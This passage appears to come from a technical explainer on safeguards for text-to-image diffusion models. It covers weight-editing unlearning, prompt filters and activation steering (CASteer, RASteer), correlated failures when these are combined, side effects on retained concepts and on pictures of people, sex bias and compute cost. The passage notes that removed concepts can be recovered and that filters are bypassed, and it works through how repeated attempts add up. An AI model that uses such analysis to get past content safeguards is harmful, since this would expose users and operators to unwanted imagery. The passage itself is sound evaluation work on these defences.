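But changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, warn that people can often recover concepts from edited models. The edit may also fail to remove the concept at all. When Novello and Tonello tried to remove Van Gogh's style from SDXL, CLIP still detected it in 86% of the images after editing with UCE and in 72% after editing with their own method. They suggest that such edits work less well on larger models because the information is spread over more parameters.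 The edited cross-attention layers have 340 million key and value parameters in SDXL, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Weight editing offers little protection when the original weights are public. It offers more if the developer edits a new model before release and never publishes the original. Even then, someone with enough skill and suitable images might restore the removed concept, but that takes more work than switching off a filter or a steering edit.

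### Combining safeguards

A hosted service can combine filtering and steering by refusing the prompts that its filter catches and steering the rest. If the filter misses 20% of unsafe requests and steering, used alone, fails on 10%, multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail on only 2% of unsafe requests.

This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

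where $m_1$ is the filter's miss rate and $m_{2|1}$ is steering's failure rate on the requests that the filter missed. If those requests are also harder to steer, $m_{2|1}$ is greater than steering's overall failure rate of 10%.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 unsafe requests are explicit and 200 are implicit. Both safeguards fail more often on the implicit ones, but within each group their failures are independent. The numbers in this table are invented.

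| Type of request | Number | Filter misses | Steering alone fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 2 |
| Implicit | 200 | 160 (80%) | 60 (30%) | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 50 |

The overall rates are still 20% and 10%, but the two safeguards now fail together on 50 requests instead of 20, and almost all of these requests are implicit. An operator who knows only the overall rates can tell only that the number is between zero, if the safeguards never fail on the same request, and 100, if the filter misses every request on which steering fails.

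Adding an output filter makes the error larger. If the filter misses 20% of unsafe images from explicit requests and 70% from implicit ones, or 30% overall, multiplying the three overall rates predicts 6 unsafe images per 1,000 requests. Calculating each type separately gives 2 × 0.2 + 48 × 0.7 = 34.

The results for T2I-RiskyPrompt show the same problem with real filters. Zhang and colleagues report results for each of their four filters alone. For political figures, 91.4% of prompts led to a risky image without a filter, and the four filters let through 19.5%, 33.6%, 99.8% and 82.8% of those prompts. If the filters failed independently, 4.9% of prompts would get past all four and lead to a risky image (the product of the five percentages).

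| Category | Keyword list alone | All four, if independent | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 17.8% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Terrifying images | 22.1% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Theft and robbery | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Other illegal content | 27.9% | 8.6% | 11.3% |

For political figures, adding three more filters to the keyword list made almost no difference. For other illegal content, the combined result was fairly close to what would be expected if the filters failed independently. This calculation is approximate because each prompt had two chances to produce a risky image. The data also contain at least one error. For weapons, the paper gives a bypass rate of 18.1% for all four filters together but 11% for the text classifier alone, which is impossible if any single filter can block a prompt.

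Two steering methods came closer to independence. Without either method, 41% of I2P images were inappropriate. Li, Shen and colleagues' safety vectors alone reduced this to 27%, and SLD alone reduced it to 15%. If each method removed the same proportion whether or not the other was running, using both should have left 15 × 27 / 41 = 9.9%. The measured result was 9%. But the detectors' estimated false-positive rate is also about 9%, so detector errors could have hidden any overlap between the methods' failures.

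A prompt filter and a steering method are more likely to fail on different requests if they use different information. CASteer and Concept Removal Guidance should therefore complement a text filter better than SteerDiff or SHIFT, whose gates use only the text. To check this, a service would need to run both safeguards on the same unsafe prompts and record how often steering fails on those the filter misses.

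Low combined rates also offer less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. At 3.4% per attempt, it is about 97%. A hosted service can limit attempts by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, but not when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

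## What else filters and steering change

A safeguard that stops nearly all unwanted content can still be a bad choice if it interferes with ordinary requests. Filters can refuse these requests, and steering can change the resulting images.

### A refusal or an altered picture

Suppose a user asks for a poster of a woman swimming in a lake. If a prompt filter wrongly blocks this as a sexual request, the user gets no picture, but she knows it and can reword the prompt, complain or go elsewhere. The operator can also count refusals and check a sample for mistakes. If the filter lets the request through, the model makes exactly the picture it would have made without a filter.

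Steering might put a swimmer in a wetsuit. The user never sees the unsteered image, so she can't tell whether the wetsuit came from steering or from the starting noise. The operator can't tell from the records either, because they list the request as successful. To find such errors, the operator has to generate some images twice from the same noise, with and without steering, and compare them.

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit of image generators, found that they often censored prompts about artistic nudity, but that prompts without the word "nude" were more likely to produce a picture. This is a weakness in the filters, but it also means an artist who gets a refusal can often find a wording that works. If steering alters the picture instead, a user who doesn't notice the change has no reason to try rewording the prompt.

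Nudity counts also miss these alterations, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a vision-language model to sort pictures into four classes (safe, partial, full and not relevant) to check whether removing a concept preserved the rest of the meaning. This should catch a picture of a lake with no swimmer, but it would probably pass one of a swimmer in a wetsuit, because that still fits the prompt.

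### Why steering changes things it should keep

CASteer subtracts a concept's direction from every patch whose activation has a positive dot product with it. This doesn't affect concepts at right angles to that direction, but related concepts usually share part of it, so the subtraction can change them too. In an example from *RASteer*, steering away from Sonic the Hedgehog turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog, probably because Sonic's steering vector and Snoopy's activations both contain features of cartoon characters in general.

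The CASteer paper reports that, at the default threshold of zero, the method's rule changed 65% of the activations from retained concepts and skipped 21% of those from the target concept. A higher threshold would leave more activations from retained concepts unchanged but skip more from the target.

The 65% is less serious than it sounds. The rule changes an activation when its dot product is positive, so it would change about half of an unrelated concept's activations even if their dot products were scattered evenly around zero. Each change is also proportional to the dot product, so many of the changes must be tiny. Still, steering alters most of a harmless picture at every layer and every step.

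### Removing the shared part

RASteer starts from a list of concepts to keep. It computes a steering vector for each of them, just as CASteer does for the target, and these vectors together span a subspace. With perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ for that subspace, one can split the target's steering vector f into two parts:

$$f = \sum_i a_i u_i + r, \qquad a_i = u_i \cdot f$$

The sum is what f shares with the retained concepts, and r is what distinguishes the target from them. The squared length of the shared part measures the overlap:

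$$o = \sum_i a_i^2$$

It lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (f lies entirely inside the subspace).

Subtracting the whole shared part would protect the retained concepts completely, at least as far as their steering vectors represent them. But when the overlap is large, most of the target's own direction would go too. RASteer therefore subtracts only the fraction 1 − o of the shared part and scales the result to length one:

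$$d = \frac{f - (1-o)\sum_i a_i u_i}{\left\lVert f - (1-o)\sum_i a_i u_i \right\rVert}$$

The new vector d replaces the old one in CASteer's clipped rule. RASteer computes a separate d for each combination of layer and denoising step because the overlap varies a lot between them.

In a two-dimensional example, the retained concept has the direction (1, 0) and the target has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The shared part is (0.6, 0) and the overlap is 0.6² = 0.36. RASteer subtracts 64% of the shared part, or (0.384, 0), which leaves (0.216, 0.8). Scaled to length one, this is about (0.26, 0.97).

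A patch with five units of the retained concept and nothing else, (5, 0), has a dot product of 3 with the original vector. With β = 2, CASteer subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.4, −4.8), which removes most of the retained concept from a patch that needed no steering. RASteer's vector has a dot product of only 1.3 with the patch and leaves about (4.3, −2.5). Subtracting the whole shared part from the original vector would have given (0, 1), which leaves the patch unchanged.

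The table repeats the calculation for a patch with five units of the target, and for a target direction of (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps more with the retained concept.

| Overlap | Vector | Retained concept left (of 5) | Target left (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Original | 1.4 | −5 |
| 0.36 | Whole shared part removed | 5 | −1.4 |
| 0.36 | RASteer | 4.3 | −3.6 |
| 0.64 | Original | −1.4 | −5 |
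| 0.64 | Whole shared part removed | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | RASteer | 0.8 | −4.5 |

At the higher overlap of 0.64, removing the whole shared part leaves 1.4 units of the target. The paper illustrates this failure with an image in which Snoopy, the target, remains recognisable. RASteer suppresses the target at both overlaps, but at 0.64 it also reduces the retained concept from 5 to 0.8. So the method preserves related concepts well when they overlap moderately with the target, but loses most of that protection when they overlap a lot.

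### How well the remedy works

*RASteer* tested this by removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu. It used CLIP to check whether each character was still recognisable. FID here compares pictures of the retained characters with the unmodified model's pictures of them, so a lower value means less change. The last two columns are averages over the three retained characters.

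| Method | Snoopy recognised | Others recognised | FID of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0 |
| SPM | 77.5% | 98.8% | 34 |
| RECE | 46.2% | 96.3% | 88 |
| ESD-u | 32.1% | 74.2% | 241 |
| CASteer | 35.0% | 95.7% | 127 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 99.5% | 71 |

RASteer does better than CASteer on all three measures. SPM changes the other characters least but leaves Snoopy recognisable in most pictures.

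Human ratings showed a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy with three methods: CASteer, SPM and Receler, the last two of which train small add-on modules. They then asked people to rank pictures of Mickey by how much they looked like him, with 1 as the best rank. SPM averaged 1.05, CASteer 2.22 and Receler 2.73. But people still found Snoopy in 44.4% of SPM's pictures, compared with 3.3% of CASteer's and none of Receler's.

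An ablation, which switches off one part of a method at a time, tested each half of RASteer. When the retained concepts were left out, which reduces RASteer to ordinary activation steering, FID for those concepts rose in every case and CLIP recognised several of them less often. When the whole shared part was removed at every layer and step, the pictures stayed closer to the original Snoopy and Van Gogh, meaning that those two concepts were removed less thoroughly. CLIP's recognition of Van Gogh's style was an exception. These results match the two-dimensional example.

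Raising β from 1.5 to 4 reduced recognition of the retained characters only from 99.3% to 98.1%, but reduced recognition of the retained painters' styles from 99.0% to 93.3%. Artists share composition, texture and colour, so their styles are probably harder to separate than cartoon characters. Steering removed Snoopy just as well without the group of layers that the paper calls "high", and the retained characters' FID fell from 70.8 to 61.7.

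RASteer's advantage over CASteer doesn't hold everywhere. Removing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the other three painters an average FID of 180 with RASteer and 168 with CASteer. But RASteer also suppressed Van Gogh more, with recognition at 18.3% compared with 34.2%. RASteer used β = 3 on this model, so if CASteer ran at its usual 2, the stronger setting may explain both differences.

The paper names three limits. The experiments cover only the Stable Diffusion family, not diffusion transformers such as FLUX. The method protects only the listed retained concepts, and may still affect concepts that the list represents poorly. When the target overlaps heavily with the retained concepts, little of the steering direction is left. The third limit is the most worrying for nudity, because people are the obvious concept to retain.

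### Good pictures that are different pictures

Nudity steering with CASteer or RASteer makes large changes to the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from ordinary COCO captions. *RASteer* compared steered pictures with the unmodified model's pictures for the same captions and noise, and found an average LPIPS distance of 0.351 for CASteer and 0.304 for RASteer. By comparison, when CASteer removed Van Gogh's style, pictures with Van Gogh in the prompt changed by 0.44. CASteer's nudity steering also appears to improve the model on COCO captions, where FID measured against real photographs fell from 14.04 to 13.02.

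Both results can be true because FID compares whole collections and LPIPS compares pairs. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three photographs. For the same captions, the feature has the values 2, 3 and 4 in the unsteered pictures and 3, 2 and 1 in the steered ones. The unsteered pictures have the same spread as the photographs, but their mean is higher by 1, so their FID is 1. The steered pictures have the same values as the photographs in a different order, so their FID is 0. Yet steering changed all three pictures, the last one from 4 to 1.

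There is also a limit on how far apart two collections with good scores can be. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance. By that measure, the unsteered pictures are √14.04, or 3.75, from the photographs, and the steered ones are √13.02, or 3.61. Two towns at those distances from a third can be up to 7.36 apart, which corresponds to an FID of 54. The measured FID between CASteer's pictures and the unsteered ones was 17.84, well within that limit. (UCE's wasn't. Its FID against photographs was 14.07 in the CASteer paper, which allows at most 56 between its pictures and the unmodified model's, but *RASteer* reports 72. The two papers must have tested UCE under different conditions.)

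CASteer seems to leave general image quality about the same. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell only slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09. The better FID isn't good evidence that steering improves pictures, because clipped steering made FID slightly worse in SDXL (from 13.29 to 13.37) and in SANA (from 22.65 to 23.51).

How much the drift matters depends on the user. Someone who wants any decent picture of a kitchen won't mind if the kettle moves to the other side of the stove, although the move raises the LPIPS score. An illustrator who has saved a prompt and its starting noise to reproduce a character will mind a lot if the face changes when the service turns on steering. Drift averages also mix intended changes with accidental ones, because some everyday photographs show surfers and bathers, whom a nudity vector would be expected to cover up.

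A prompt filter does not change the images generated from the prompts it passes. Steering methods that first check the text, such as SteerDiff, can come close to this, but they miss prompts that lead to unwanted content without suggesting it in their wording.

### People who disappear with the nudity

Pictures of nudity always include a person, and Xie and colleagues, who steered video models, describe nudity as deeply entangled with human structure. They say this makes it hard to suppress without degrading pictures of people in general. Average scores on COCO captions can hide this damage because many of the captions don't mention a person.

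In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim and colleagues measured how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still generate people after they removed nudity from it. They generated pictures from prompts containing the word "person" and used CLIP to compare each picture with that word and with the names of 80 kinds of object. Their CARE score is the share of pictures for which "person" was the best match.

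| Method | CARE score for "person" | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.97 | 31.4 |
| SPM | 0.96 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 29.3 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 30.5 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 30.5 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 31.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 29.3 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 29.1 |

AdvUnlearn and MACE have the same CLIP score, the standard measure, even though AdvUnlearn fails to produce a recognisable person in about two thirds of the pictures and MACE almost always succeeds. This failure also casts doubt on AdvUnlearn's nudity results, which look excellent when one counts only explicit body parts, because a model that often fails to draw people will rarely draw naked people.

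The CARE score has its own problems. It agreed well with human counts of the retained concepts (a correlation of 0.905), except that people did find figures in STEREO's pictures, though badly degraded ones. Some values differ between the paper's tables, such as 0.83 and 0.96 for RECE. The paper also reports that AdvUnlearn remains among the weakest methods when SigLIP, another network, replaces CLIP, but the table gives it the highest value, 0.80, so either the text or the table is wrong.

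ReCARE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, edits a model's weights using a list of concepts to keep. To build the list automatically, it uses CLIP to find the words that best match a set of nude images, then discards those that are too close to nudity or unrelated to it. The remaining words guide the training. A similar process could supply the concepts that RASteer retains, though the cut-off for closeness to nudity needs thought. Kim and colleagues treat "body" as too close to keep, but a medical publisher might want to keep it.

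All the methods in this test change the model's weights or add trained modules, so the test doesn't show whether activation steering also removes people from images. CASteer may do less damage, because both prompts in each of its pairs describe people, and what they share mostly cancels out. But the cancellation is imperfect, and even a small remainder would affect every picture of a person. Running the same prompts through CASteer and RASteer would be an easy way to find out.

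Images of clothed people in situations where nudity is common are a harder test of whether a method removes only nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), whose method uses both text and images to define what to remove, shows yoga and showering scenes that were preserved when nudity was removed. These are only examples, so they don't establish how often the method preserves such scenes.

### Women and men

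Removing nudity might affect women more than men if a model associates nudity mainly with women. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the weight-editing method RECE, found that nearly every method it tested removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. The paper's explanation is that Stable Diffusion tends to draw women when given the word "nudity".

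*RASteer* provides counts that can be used to check newer methods. On I2P, the unmodified model produced 182 detections of exposed female breasts and 43 of exposed male chests. The table shows how many remained.

| Method | Female breasts left | Male chests left |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 10 (5%) | 8 (19%) |
| RECE | 5 (3%) | 7 (16%) |
| MACE | 16 (9%) | 3 (7%) |
| UCE | 45 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| SAeUron | 92 (51%) | 22 (51%) |
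| CASteer | 4 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| RASteer | 3 (2%) | 0 (0%) |

ESD-u and RECE show the expected bias, UCE shows the reverse, and the three activation steering methods treat both sexes about equally. CASteer's prompt pairs may help it do this. Their 15 subjects include six that name women or girls and six that name men or boys, so the vector doesn't depend only on what the model draws for "nudity".

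Even if steering removes nudity equally well for men and women, it may not treat ordinary pictures of them equally, and most users care more about those. CASteer's other three subjects are "two people", "group of people" and "a human", and they supply 42 of the 210 pairs. If adding "nudity" to one of these prompts makes the model draw women instead of men, the two images differ in sex as well as clothing, and the steering vector partly encodes "woman". Clothed women would then have larger dot products with the vector than clothed men, and steering would alter their pictures more. This effect is plausible but hasn't been measured. An operator could test for it by comparing the drift for "a woman reading" and "a man reading".

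Prompt filters can have unequal effects too. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* argues that censoring subjects such as menstruation and childbirth could reinforce taboos and make it harder for women to discuss their health. An outsider can detect this kind of bias by submitting prompts and recording which ones the service refuses. Biased steering is much harder to detect without access to the model, because an outsider can't generate the unsteered picture for comparison.

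### What each safeguard costs to run

A prompt filter is the only safeguard here that can save more computing time than it uses, because every refusal avoids generating an image. If an image takes three seconds to generate, a filter like Latent Guard, which takes about a millisecond, saves time overall if it refuses more than one request in 3,000. The language model that Liu and colleagues tested took 0.383 seconds, so it would have to refuse more than one request in eight, assuming it runs on the same hardware as the image model.

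Ordinary guidance makes two noise predictions per step. Steering with Safe Latent Diffusion or Concept Removal Guidance adds a third, so 50 steps take 150 predictions instead of 100. A negative prompt replaces one of the usual two, so it adds none. The proportional increase is larger for fast models such as SDXL-Turbo, which Gaintseva and colleagues ran with guidance switched off. Such a model needs only one prediction per step, and Safe Latent Diffusion would triple that.

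Activation steering adds very little arithmetic. For an activation of 1,280 numbers, the dot product and the subtraction take about 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 operations per patch. Multiplying that activation by a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix takes about 2 × 1,280², or 3.3 million, operations. The edit therefore adds less than 0.2% to the arithmetic of one such multiplication, and each layer contains several. RASteer's rule has the same form as CASteer's, so it requires no more computation per image once the operator has computed the adjusted vectors.

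| Safeguard | Extra work for each image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | A text search | Writing the list |
| Language-model filter | One model call | Writing the policy |
| Negative prompt | None if guidance is already on | Writing the text |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | One more noise prediction per step | Writing the text |
| CASteer | A dot product and a subtraction per patch at each steered layer | 28 minutes for SDXL, 18 for SANA |
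| RASteer | The same as CASteer | Vectors for the target and every retained concept |
| CASteer folded into the weights | None | The same as CASteer, plus new weights |

The preparation times for CASteer apply to removing nudity, using 210 prompt pairs on one older graphics card. Preparation time varies much more among weight-editing methods. Kim and colleagues report about half a minute for RECE, 28 minutes for ReCARE and almost 22 hours for AdvUnlearn.

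Folding the edit into the weights rules out clipping and applies the edit to every request. A service that wants to steer for children but not for a medical publisher must therefore keep both the original and edited versions of the affected layers, or steer at run time, which takes extra computation.
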